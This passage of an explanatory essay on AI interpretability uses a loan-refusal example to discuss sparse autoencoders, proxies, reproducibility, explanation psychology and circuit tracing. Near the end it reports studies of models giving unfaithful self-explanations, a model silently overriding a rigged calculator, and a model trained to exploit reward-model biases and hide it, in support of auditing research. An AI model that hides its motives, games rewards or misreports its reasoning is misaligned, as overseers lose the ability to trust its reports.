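Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that keep some components at or near random values. The partly random versions did about as well on an automatic test of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on making targeted edits to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). One of these versions could still learn a lot, because each direction can move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point falls to 0.8. That leaves room for a learned component of 0.6, which is a strong signal in a space with thousands of dimensions. Even so, the result means that a good score on these tests can't certify that the features are the right ones.

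The tests have other problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) recommends abandoning two standard measures, partly because they can get worse the longer an autoencoder trains. In a comparison of four variants of one design, only 7 of 34 measures showed differences clearly beyond chance. Four of those seven measure how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations, which is weak evidence given Korznikov and colleagues' experiment.

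In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and concluded that separate evidence is needed to show that a feature's label is accurate, that the feature is useful for prediction, and that it plays a role in the model's computation. They also point out that an autoencoder can split one concept among several features, or let a specialised feature take over part of a broader one. So even if a feature labelled "debt" in the lender's network had a value of zero for Ana, the network might still have taken her debt into account.

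### Changing one concept and nothing else

Even a reliable detector for a concept doesn't let a tester change that concept alone. Doshi-Velez and colleagues asked how to show that a security system that uses images of faces does not discriminate by gender. The test would need a second face similar in every way except gender. Gender isn't stored in any one pixel, so the tester has to decide which differences belong to it. Jaw shape probably does, but hair length, make-up and beards are harder to classify. If the tester changes all of them, a change in the result might be due to the hair. If the tester changes only the jaw, the new face might resemble few real people. Experimenters who send out matched résumés have an easier task, because they can replace a name without changing the rest of the text.

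Image generators can now draw such a pair of faces in seconds, but they don't remove the need to choose, because they learn what to change from photographs in which gender is correlated with many other features. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) reports similar mixing in concept models trained on photographs of celebrities. In models that used one common image-and-text system for their labels, the scores for "goatee", "no beard" and "smiling" were among the most informative about other concepts.

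The tester could also leave the picture unchanged and shift the network's activations along a "gender" direction, but that risks creating activations that no real face would produce. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case, reported by Makelov and colleagues, in which such an edit changed a model's answer through a route that had been inactive before the edit. The change therefore didn't reveal how the model normally worked. A more cautious approach is to test many pairs of faces that differ in various ways and report which differences affected the result.

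### Proxies

Gender is spread over many features, which makes it hard to change in a photograph and hard to delete from a dataset. Suppose a lender removes applicants' ethnic group from its data but keeps their district, and its model deducts 5 points from everyone in the south. If 80% of one group and 20% of another live there, the first group loses 4 points on average and the second loses 1, because district acts as a proxy for ethnic group.

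Weak proxies become stronger when combined. Suppose two groups are equal in size and three independent yes-or-no facts each indicate the right group 80% of the time. A majority vote among the three is right about 90% of the time. A model with thousands of inputs, such as Ana's transactions, could identify the group much more accurately without anyone intending it.

To discover the 3-point gap between the groups, an auditor has to know which group each applicant belongs to. Otherwise, the deduction for the south looks like any other geographical rule. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore argued that the law must allow developers to collect protected information to test for its use, and must stop anyone in the organisation from using it for other purposes. The law can make collecting it difficult. American credit rules, for example, have generally barred lenders outside the mortgage market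 from asking applicants about their race or sex, with exceptions, including one for lenders that test themselves.

Rane and colleagues trained a network on brain scans to distinguish middle-aged and older binge drinkers from other people. It was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON identified sex as a shortcut the network was using. Without a record of each participant's sex, the researchers could have mistaken that part of the network's success for a sign of alcohol's effect on the brain.

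### Terms that nobody listed

Lawyers often learn which facts matter only once a lawsuit is under way. A doctor can answer "Did the patient's age affect your decision?" even if nobody had mentioned age before, though the answer may not be accurate. Doshi-Velez and colleagues claimed that AI systems can't answer questions about a new term like this without additional training data. They added that if nobody had measured age, nobody could identify its proxies. They suggested workarounds such as quickly training a model to recognise the new term or having the two sides agree on a substitute. A court could also hold the missing information against the company that should have had it.

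Language models have made new terms much easier to add. Suppose Ana's lawyer suspects that the lender's network penalises recently divorced applicants. A language model can read the stored transactions of thousands of applicants and mark the likely divorces. An expert can then compare refusal rates between the marked applicants and the rest, or use the labels to train a probe. Nobody has to label thousands of cases by hand or retrain the lender's network.

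The accuracy of such labels varies widely. Debole and colleagues compared human labels for photographs with labels from three models that connect images and text. In the table, the first figure is precision (the share of the model's labels that matched the human ones) and the second is recall (the share of the human labels that the model also produced).

| Labelling model | Birds | Celebrity faces | Computer-drawn shapes |
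|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53%, 58% | 58%, 65% | 32%, 30% |
| Grounding DINO | 97%, 90% | 56%, 54% | 18%, 64% |
| LLaVA | 92%, 66% | 69%, 67% | 13%, 13% |

These models are old or small, and current ones would almost certainly do better, especially on the shapes, which a person could describe at a glance. The bird results may overstate how well the models do, because the standard concept labels describe the species, not the individual photograph.

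Madsen and colleagues used machine labels for text on a far larger scale to train Steerling-8B, the language model with a built-in concept layer. One language model attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages, and automatic steps merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. A smaller model then learned to assign the concepts to the rest of the training text. A language model rated the smaller model's assignments on passages held back from that model's training. The average rating was 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that the concept was at least minimally present.

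Madsen and colleagues also checked whether the concepts made sense to people by showing nine participants the words most typical of each of 100 concepts, without the concept's name. The participants found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and judged the words incoherent in 17%. When people rated names for some of these lists without knowing who had written the names, they rated the machine-written ones at least about as highly as those from other participants.

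Accurate labels for the data still don't reveal what a model used to make its decision. In Debole and colleagues' experiments with pictures of celebrities, the models trained on machine-made labels predicted gender almost perfectly, but their scores for the concepts were much less accurate (0.32 to 0.51, compared with 0.75 for a model trained on human labels). Such a model's explanation for classing someone as male might cite a necktie that wasn't in the picture. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the part of a model named "sports" might also carry information about gender. Removing that part would change the output by exactly the predicted amount, but the name would describe only part of the reason.

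The labelling model can also introduce proxies. If it guesses applicants' ages from their graduation dates, "age" will seem to matter whenever the lender's network responds to graduation dates. Checking for this requires true ages for at least a sample of applicants. If the files contain no trace of age, no model can recover it. The 2017 claim is therefore out of date about how much new data is required, though some is still needed. It also assumes that the lender still has the old cases.

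### What it takes to rerun a decision

It is enough for Ana's original lender to keep her three inputs as they stood on the day of the decision, the formula and the threshold. Suppose the lender has kept her inputs but can run only its refitted formula, with the debt deduction of 0.6. Her score is then 22 instead of 25. Both scores mean a refusal, so the mistake is easy to overlook, but an explanation based on the refitted formula would be wrong, because it would imply that she would have been refused even with a debt of 20.

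A system built on a language model needs a much longer record.

| What to store | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The full input, including the operator's standing instructions | Different instructions can lead to a different decision on the same application |
| The exact model version and its settings | The provider may have updated or withdrawn the model |
| The random seed | The software may choose different words each time |
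| The text of any documents the system retrieved | Someone may have edited or deleted them |
| The results of any tools it used | A search of Ana's credit file may return something different today |
| Details of the software and hardware | Different machines can round numbers differently |

The record has to contain the documents and tool results themselves. A log entry that reads "searched credit file" doesn't preserve what the search found. If each step uses the result of the previous one, a single missing result can make every later step impossible to repeat.

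### Why the same request can get different answers

Doshi-Velez and colleagues listed reproducible results among the strengths of machines. Ana's formula has this strength, but a language model running on a company's servers can give different answers to identical requests. Part of the variation is deliberate. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Fixing the random seed, or always taking the most likely word, removes the deliberate part.

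The rest comes from rounding. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Companies process many customers' requests together, and their software may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests there are. The result for Ana can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The differences are usually tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model chooses, and every later word depends on that choice.

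In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one request 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight language model, with the model set to always choose the most likely next word. They got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on other requests, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for a batch of work from 26 to 42 seconds.

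If exact repetition isn't possible, an investigator can run each version of a case many times and compare the rates. Suppose the system refuses Ana's application in 90 runs out of 100, but in only 30 out of 100 without the missed payment. The missed payment clearly matters, yet a single run of each version would show a refusal turning into an approval only 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7), so one test could easily mislead. Even a thousand runs would establish only how the system tends to treat her application, and couldn't prove that the run that refused her would have approved her without the missed payment.

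### Logs and human notes

The law already requires some records. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must log events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for credit scorers. The duties don't expressly require logs complete enough to rerun a decision. American credit rules require lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the recorded information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after telling the applicant the result. The rules don't specifically mention the version of the model.

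Doshi-Velez and colleagues observed that people rarely have a duty to document their decisions. Many medical providers do require doctors to write notes on each visit, even though it takes extra time. In most other cases, society can wait until someone asks for an explanation before considering whether it is worth producing. A company that uses software to make decisions has to consider this in advance, and it may have good reasons to delete data, such as saving storage and protecting privacy.

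A note that a doctor writes during a consultation shows what she considered important before she knew that the patient would sue. But it contains only what she chose to write down, and nobody can repeat the consultation with one symptom changed. A complete log of a model's decision need not contain any reasons, but an investigator can use it to test explanations that nobody had thought of when the decision was made, provided that the company can still run the model.

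## Choosing which cause to mention, and justifying the decision

A lender with complete records and suitable terms could make hundreds of true statements about why its software refused Ana. She would expect only one or two from a loan officer. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to learn how people choose which of an event's many causes to mention. He found that people compare what happened with what the listener expected, pick one or two causes that explain the difference, and leave out whatever the listener already knows.

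### The contrast behind the question

In one of Miller's examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. They might have expected her to leave it closed, to open the window instead, or to let Michael open the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but a bad one if it was turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action. Philosophers call the event that happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. According to Peter Lipton, a good answer names a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

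Ana's question is ambiguous in the same way. She might be thinking of her own successful application last year, of Ben, or of a colleague called Dan.

| Ana's comparison | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Score | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herself last year | 50 | 30 | 0 | 35, approve | her missed payment |
| Ben | 50 | 20 | 1 | 30, approve | her debt |
| Dan | 60 | 30 | 1 | 35, approve | her income |

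Each answer is short because it can ignore everything the two cases share. Lipton argued that explaining why something happened, rather than not happening, would require listing all of its causes. Similarly, the search for a guaranteed explanation of Ana's refusal returned her entire application.

People are good at working out the foil from context and tone of voice. An attribution method can use a foil but can't infer it, so someone has to supply it. With Ben as the baseline, SHAP gives Ana's debt a contribution of −5 and her other features zero, which is the right answer if she was comparing herself with Ben.

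When a question has no stated foil, Miller suggests comparing the case with a normal one. For example, a patient diagnosed with glaucoma could learn how they differ from typical people without it. Normality is a better reason than most for choosing a baseline, though somebody still has to decide who counts as typical. Some philosophers deny that every question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber argue that people who ask out of curiosity often want the whole chain of causes.

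### Which causes people pick

When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, "faulty seals" was a better explanation than "oxygen in the atmosphere", although the explosion needed both. Oxygen is present at every shuttle launch, but faulty seals are unusual. If nearly all the lender's applicants owe about 30, Ana's debt is like the oxygen. Few people would mention it, even though it takes 15 points off her score, more than the missed payment does.

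Miller describes several experiments on this preference for the abnormal. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a story in which a teenager on drugs drives a truck into Mr Jones's car and kills him. In one version, Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home, and in the other, he had taken his normal route but left work early. Participants imagined being his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "if only". Those who read about the unusual route were more likely to change the route, and those who read about the early departure were more likely to change the time. When participants imagined being the teenager's relatives, they more often changed something the teenager had done.

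People also prefer causes that somebody could have controlled. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues told participants about Mr Bianchi, who got home late and found his wife unconscious. She later died. Four things had delayed him, but the only one he chose was stopping at a bar. Participants overwhelmingly picked the stop at the bar as the event to undo, wherever it came in the sequence.

Whether an action broke a rule also has a large effect on how strongly people rate it as a cause. Samland and Waldmann described a university department where only administrative assistants may take pens from the cupboard. A professor and an assistant each take one, which leaves none. Participants' ratings of the professor's action as a cause of the shortage were more than three times as high as their ratings of the assistant's. A Shapley calculation would divide the blame equally, because the two actions are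 interchangeable. When breaking a rule had a good result, as when an unauthorised intern helped a patient get a drug that cured them, participants rated the rule-breaker's action only slightly higher than the other person's.

Moral judgement even affects whether people think an outcome was intentional. In Joshua Knobe's experiment, a company chairman approves a profitable programme and says he doesn't care about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of participants said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said he had helped intentionally.

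When people name a cause, they are often partly assigning blame. An explanation system that imitated them might emphasise Ana's missed payment because she broke an agreement, even if her debt had lowered her score more. Her lender would have to decide whether it wanted to give her that explanation.

People's preference for simple explanations can also mislead them. In one study, participants read about Cheryl, who had gained weight and felt tired and sick. They preferred a single explanation, pregnancy, to a combination of three. Tania Lombrozo later told people how common different diseases were, and many still chose a single disease over a more likely combination, switching only when the combination was much more likely.

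Computer scientists have tried to formalise part of this process. Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. When Ben's second application scored 5, a higher income alone could have got him the loan, so his income has a responsibility of 1. His debt could make the difference only if someone first removed his missed payment, so its responsibility is ½. In an experiment where teams counted triangles, a modified version of this measure predicted how people shared out responsibility better than a simple counterfactual test did. It doesn't help with Ana, though. Changing any one of her three features could have got her the loan, so each of them scores 1.

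### Fitting the answer to the listener

Ben Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight. Participants then explained the assault to someone they believed already knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. They chose causes they thought the listener didn't know.

The listener's purpose also matters. In an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, four people could each correctly explain a fatal road accident in a different way. A doctor would attribute it to bleeding, a barrister to a negligent driver, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a town planner to tall shrubs at the corner.

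Suppose Ana's lender raised its deduction for a missed payment from 5 points to 10 last month. Under the old rule, she would have scored 30 and got the loan. Ana, a regulator and one of the lender's engineers all ask why the software refused her.

Asher and colleagues argue that an explanation should correct the belief that led the person to ask. Ana had assumed that her application was good enough, so she might need to hear that the missed payment made the difference, or that an income of 55 would be enough. The regulator wants to know whether the lender treated her lawfully, so a good answer is that the software used only her income, debt and payment record, and weighted them as it does for everyone else. The engineer wants to know why an applicant who would have passed last month failed this month, so for the engineer the cause is the new deduction.

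These answers are all true and don't conflict. An attribution would list how much each feature of Ana's application contributed, and a counterfactual search would offer one or more of several valid changes. Neither method indicates which result matters to whom. Neither would produce the engineer's answer, because it concerns a change to the formula and both methods describe the application. A developer could write a separate template for each audience, but then the developer, not the software, would be choosing what was relevant.

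Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, distinguish functional understanding, such as knowing that a switch turns on a light, from structural understanding, such as knowing how the circuit works. Ana can manage with functional understanding, while the engineer needs structural understanding.

Giving everyone all the information also carries a risk. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant facts about the student made the predictions less extreme in both cases, apparently because people assumed the facts mattered. The effect disappeared when the researchers said they had chosen the information at random. If a lender sent Ana 40 factors, she might therefore give less weight to the two that decided her case.

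### Reasons, causes and justifications

The psychologist Bertram Malle built a theory of explanation on the difference between reasons and causes. It is natural to ask for someone's reasons for choosing a book, but odd to ask for "his causes" for falling over. Miller considers Malle's theory the most complete account of how people explain behaviour. When an action is intentional, people usually explain it by citing the person's beliefs and desires. They may also cite the background to those reasons, such as the person's character or culture, or whatever enabled the action to succeed. For unintentional behaviour, they cite only causes.

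A loan officer could tell Ana, "I thought you would struggle to repay, and I don't want to make loans that fail." The lender's formula has no such belief or aim. Her missed payment lowered the score because the formula contains the number 10, and the reason for that number has to come from whoever chose it or chose the procedure that produced it. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019), in *Transparency As Design Publicity*, therefore propose explaining an algorithm as a product that people designed to serve particular goals. They warn that explaining only its individual decisions could mislead the public about the values built into it.

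A justification shows why a decision is good. It need not describe how anyone reached the decision, so it can differ from an explanation. In the earlier example of a lender that deducted 5 points from everyone in the south, an auditor could fully explain the effect of district and still conclude that the lender should not have used it. A loan officer who turned Ana down because he disliked her accent could justify the refusal by pointing to her debt, though her debt would not explain it.

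Evidence about who repays would only partly justify the 10-point deduction. Suppose 4% of past borrowers with clean records failed to repay, compared with 12% of those with one missed payment. A missed payment would then help predict failure to repay, but 88% of borrowers with one would still have repaid. Whether the lender should turn away 88 borrowers who would repay to avoid 12 who wouldn't depends on how much it loses when a loan fails and how much it cares about people it refuses unnecessarily.

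Even good statistics may not satisfy Ana. Miller compares a statistical answer to telling a student who got 50% in an exam that most students got about 50%. The student wants to know what was wrong with their own paper. Similarly, the default rate explains why the lender has a rule about missed payments, but gives little information about whether Ana herself is likely to default.

American credit law entitles Ana to an explanation but not a justification. Muralidharan and Savulescu think this is the wrong priority, arguing that people who want to challenge decisions need justifiable algorithms and that pursuing transparent ones would be a mistake. That seems too strong in Ana's case, because she can't object to the 10-point deduction until she knows that the lender applied it. *What we owe to decision-subjects* argues that using opaque systems can also violate a duty to give proper consideration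 to the person concerned.

### Fluent justifications from language models

When Miller wrote his review, he knew of no work that used people's known biases to select an explanation from a set of causes. Language models have since made selection much easier. A current model can write suitable answers for Ana, the regulator and the engineer within seconds if it is given Ana's application, the lender's formula and a sentence about who is asking. If Ana mentions Ben, the model can infer that she wants a comparison with him. It can also explain why lenders worry about missed payments.

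But a language model can write an equally good answer without any information about what caused the decision. If it is describing the lender's formula, someone can check its answer against that formula, but there is no simple formula to check if the language model made the decision itself. Suppose it refused Ana because of her district but said her debt was too high. Ana might believe it, spend a year paying off her debt, apply again and be refused again.

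Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that researchers should judge such self-explanations by whether they help people make informed decisions and act on them, as well as by their faithfulness. One of their arguments is that the usual tests of faithfulness, such as deleting words from the input, suit language models badly.

The paper suggests several uses for self-explanations. A language model could put a technical explanation into plain words for someone without training. It could also set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. Several models could give a committee opposing arguments. The paper proposes experiments to measure whether people decide more accurately with the explanations than without them, but it doesn't report any such experiments.

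Herrewijnen and colleagues accept the objection that an unfaithful explanation can lead people to take the wrong action. They write that such an explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", and they want usefulness to complement faithfulness, not replace it. They also cite studies in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. Yet they recommend treating a model's self-explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as faithful accounts of how it reached its answer.

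That recommendation is safe when the reader can check the explanation against other evidence. A doctor can compare an argument for a diagnosis with the patient's test results, so what led the model to produce the argument matters little. Ana has no such evidence about her refusal. She can test the explanation only by acting on it, so it is useful to her only if it is faithful.

The person giving an explanation may also have different goals from the person receiving it. Miller noted that if the aim is to win someone's trust, a convincing explanation could sometimes work better than a more likely one. A lender that wanted fewer complaints would have an incentive to favor convincing explanations, and a language model would make them easy to produce.

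### Is it a double standard to ask more of machines?

A loan officer's account of why he refused Ana could be just as convincing and just as false. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, conclude that society holds machines to an unrealistically high standard because it overestimates how transparent people are. They quote a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a well-dressed young applicant than an unshaven one. The checker may not realise that appearance influenced the decision, and people readily invent reasons afterwards. According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues similarly think people demand more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

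The argument relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three levels of explanation. One can explain a system's behaviour by what it is made of (the physical level), how its parts work together (the design level), or what it believes and wants (the intentional level). An intentional explanation of why Mary stayed at home on Saturday is that she overspent last week and is saving for a house. Judges and officials also explain their decisions at the intentional level. Zerilli and colleagues say that nobody has ever required more of them, and want explanations of algorithms to resemble theirs rather than describe a system's internal workings.

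A 2018 report by a House of Lords committee said that no AI system should have a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues object that the delay would affect the fields that could gain most from neural networks, and that human decision-makers in those fields don't meet the standard either.

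Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. Someone who accepts the first premise can still reject the second, because people's failings don't show that machines couldn't do better.

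Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, make roughly this argument. They start from the principle that important decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost, which they believe Zerilli and colleagues share. Their main example is the crash of a Boeing 737 Max on Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's automatic stability system relied heavily on one sensor. When that sensor malfunctioned and reported the wrong angle, the system pushed the nose down. An explanation at the intentional level is that the system "believed" the plane was going up and "decided" to correct it. That explanation doesn't tell engineers that one faulty sensor could cause a crash, which they need to know to prevent another.

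Günther and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that people sometimes also explain human behaviour at the design level. If someone swears uncontrollably because of a neurological disorder, the disorder explains the swearing better than any supposed wish to offend. But scientists can rarely explain a human decision by tracing it through the brain, while engineers can often examine how an algorithm works. Engineers can also redesign the algorithm, so they are more responsible for what it does than for what other people do. Günther and Kasirzadeh therefore defend a double standard as the default and allow exceptions where it would prevent a valuable use of an opaque system.

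The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In a later paper, Zerilli argues that an intentional explanation will often be enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified, and considers when a deeper one is necessary. Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the two sides have different audiences in mind. Ana doesn't need to know how the lender's software works internally, but an engineer investigating a fault does.

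We can also demand more of a machine without examining its internal workings. Rerunning Ana's application without the missed payment takes almost no effort, so by Günther and Kasirzadeh's principle the lender should do it.

The evidence from such a test is also useful because a language model that tells Ana her missed payment was decisive will not take account of that explanation in its next decision unless someone has designed the system to do so. A loan officer who gives her the same reason puts himself under some pressure to treat the next applicant the same way, so giving the reason can help make it true.

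## Tracing the model's internal steps

An engineer looking for a fault needs to know how a system reached its answer, and testing it from the outside may not be enough. Suppose two lenders use the formula that led to Ana's refusal but program it differently. The first adds the deductions for debt and missed payments, then subtracts the total from income. The second subtracts the debt deduction from income, then the deduction for missed payments. Both programs give every applicant the same score, so an engineer couldn't tell them apart by submitting test applications.

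The intermediate results in a neural network are called activations. They are easy to store, but it is hard to work out what these millions of numbers represent and which of them affected the answer.

### Activation patching

Activation patching means copying an intermediate value from one run of a model into another and seeing what changes. To compare the two lenders' programs, an engineer could use the application of Cleo, who got her loan with an income of 56, a debt of 40 and no missed payments. The engineer runs Cleo's application and saves the intermediate value, then runs Ana's application, replaces her intermediate value with Cleo's, and lets the program finish.

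| Program | Intermediate value | Ana's value | Cleo's value | Ana's score after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lender | total deductions | 25 | 20 | 50 − 20 = 30, approve |
| Second lender | income minus debt deduction | 35 | 36 | 36 − 10 = 26, refuse |

The swap reverses the decision in one program and not in the other, so it reveals a difference that no application could.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a similar swap on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found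 the internal features that represented California. They then ran the Dallas sentence with its Texas features suppressed and the California ones activated. The model answered "Sacramento", so the state was an intermediate step. They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin operating alongside that step.

Patches often fail. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) copied selected features from a donor run using the formula

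h′ = h + λ Σ [zⱼ(donor) − zⱼ(original)] dⱼ

where h is the original activation, zⱼ is the value of feature j in each run, dⱼ is the feature's direction and λ sets the strength of the edit. The aim was to change which verb a small language model preferred. With five features copied, the average success rate on GPT-2 ranged from 0% to 9%, depending on the set of features. That doesn't prove the features were irrelevant, because the edit leaves the rest of the activation in place, and the original information may survive there. A successful patch can mislead too, as in the case described earlier where an edit worked through a route that had been inactive before.

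Researchers also have to guess which parts of the model to patch. A large model computes thousands of numbers for every word at each of its many layers, so they need a way to find promising candidates.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which of a model's internal features contributed to which others as the model produced one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. Most language models are transformers, whose layers have two main parts. Attention moves information from one word to another, and a multi-layer perceptron processes the information at each word. The method replaces the perceptrons with something easier to interpret.

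1. Researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the perceptrons' outputs using features of which only a few are active at a time. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates a calculation instead of rebuilding a single set of activations. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They build a version of the model for one particular prompt. They fix its attention at the pattern from the original run and add a correction wherever the transcoder is wrong, so that this version gives exactly the original output.
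3. They calculate how much each active feature s contributes to each later feature t, which is the activation of s multiplied by the weight connecting s to t. This is the same sum that makes Ana's debt worth 30 × −0.5 = −15 points.
4. They remove the features and connections that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of items in the graph to a tenth and reduces the share of behaviour explained by only 20%.
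5. They read passages of text that activate each remaining feature, give it a label, and group similar features by hand.
6. They suppress or activate some of these groups in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same output as the original in a different way. In the Dallas example, the graph suggested that Texas was an intermediate step, and swapping it for California confirmed this.

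### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

The researchers also asked the model to calculate 36 + 59, and it answered 95 without writing out any working. The graph showed calculations running in parallel. One path dealt only with the final digits. Its features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for that pair, which activated features for a sum ending in 5. Another path estimated the size of the answer, combining values near 36 and near 60 to get a sum near 92. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision.

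Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the activation of one group of features at a time. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the final digit. Suppressing "ends in 9" should then have given 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. They therefore warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the features for approximate size disrupted the estimate but did not affect the final-digit path.

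When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same parallel paths as before.

The answer of 98 doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. The size estimate is better evidence against it. If the model had been carrying, disrupting the final digits should have disrupted the total as well, but the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly active. The model's explanation was right that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5, and apparently wrong about the rest. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

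Knowing the steps also helped the researchers understand behaviour that did not obviously involve arithmetic. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model was apparently adding the volume number to a date around the journal's founding to get 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998.

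### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, and they say that even in these cases the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

One large gap in the graphs is that they don't explain attention. They show what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. When the model had to choose among three dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it answered "B" because of features active on option B, but not how it had identified 1945 as correct. The same problem could arise with a language model choosing between "approve" and "refuse" for Ana. Anthropic's researchers have since extended the graphs to attention, though many questions about attention remain open.

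The corrections in the second step leave another gap, because nobody can interpret them. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a misspelled request, in scrambled capitals, for malicious software. The graph for those words consisted almost entirely of corrections, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also normally omit inactive features, although a feature's absence can be decisive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. If the model then invents a fact about that person, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" features were inactive.

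Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graphs with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The graphs' predictions were much worse for effects many layers later. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the approach to an image generator and reports accuracy comparable to the 2025 results, in a related but not identical test.

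A graph also takes an expert an hour or two to understand, plus time for the follow-up experiments. That is reasonable for investigating a serious fault, but a lender couldn't do it for every application it refuses.

### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method whose output anyone can read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of a language model. One stays as it is and supplies the activations. The second, called the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The third, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

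‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the description and R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer match.

This formula doesn't require z to make sense to a person, so the researchers first train the verbalizer on text written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They give Opus a passage and ask what a language model reading it must be "thinking about". A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from this style. The finished systems recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations, compared with 30–40% after the initial training.

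The descriptions have helped researchers find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began its reply, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

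In another test, researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a calculator they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph supported this. In the graph, features for "ends in 91" from the model's own calculation outweighed features for "ends in 92" from the calculator's output.

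### The auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a model whose hidden motive was already known. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about a fictional study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases in these models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught Claude to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent acting as auditor had to discover the single motive behind the odd behaviour.

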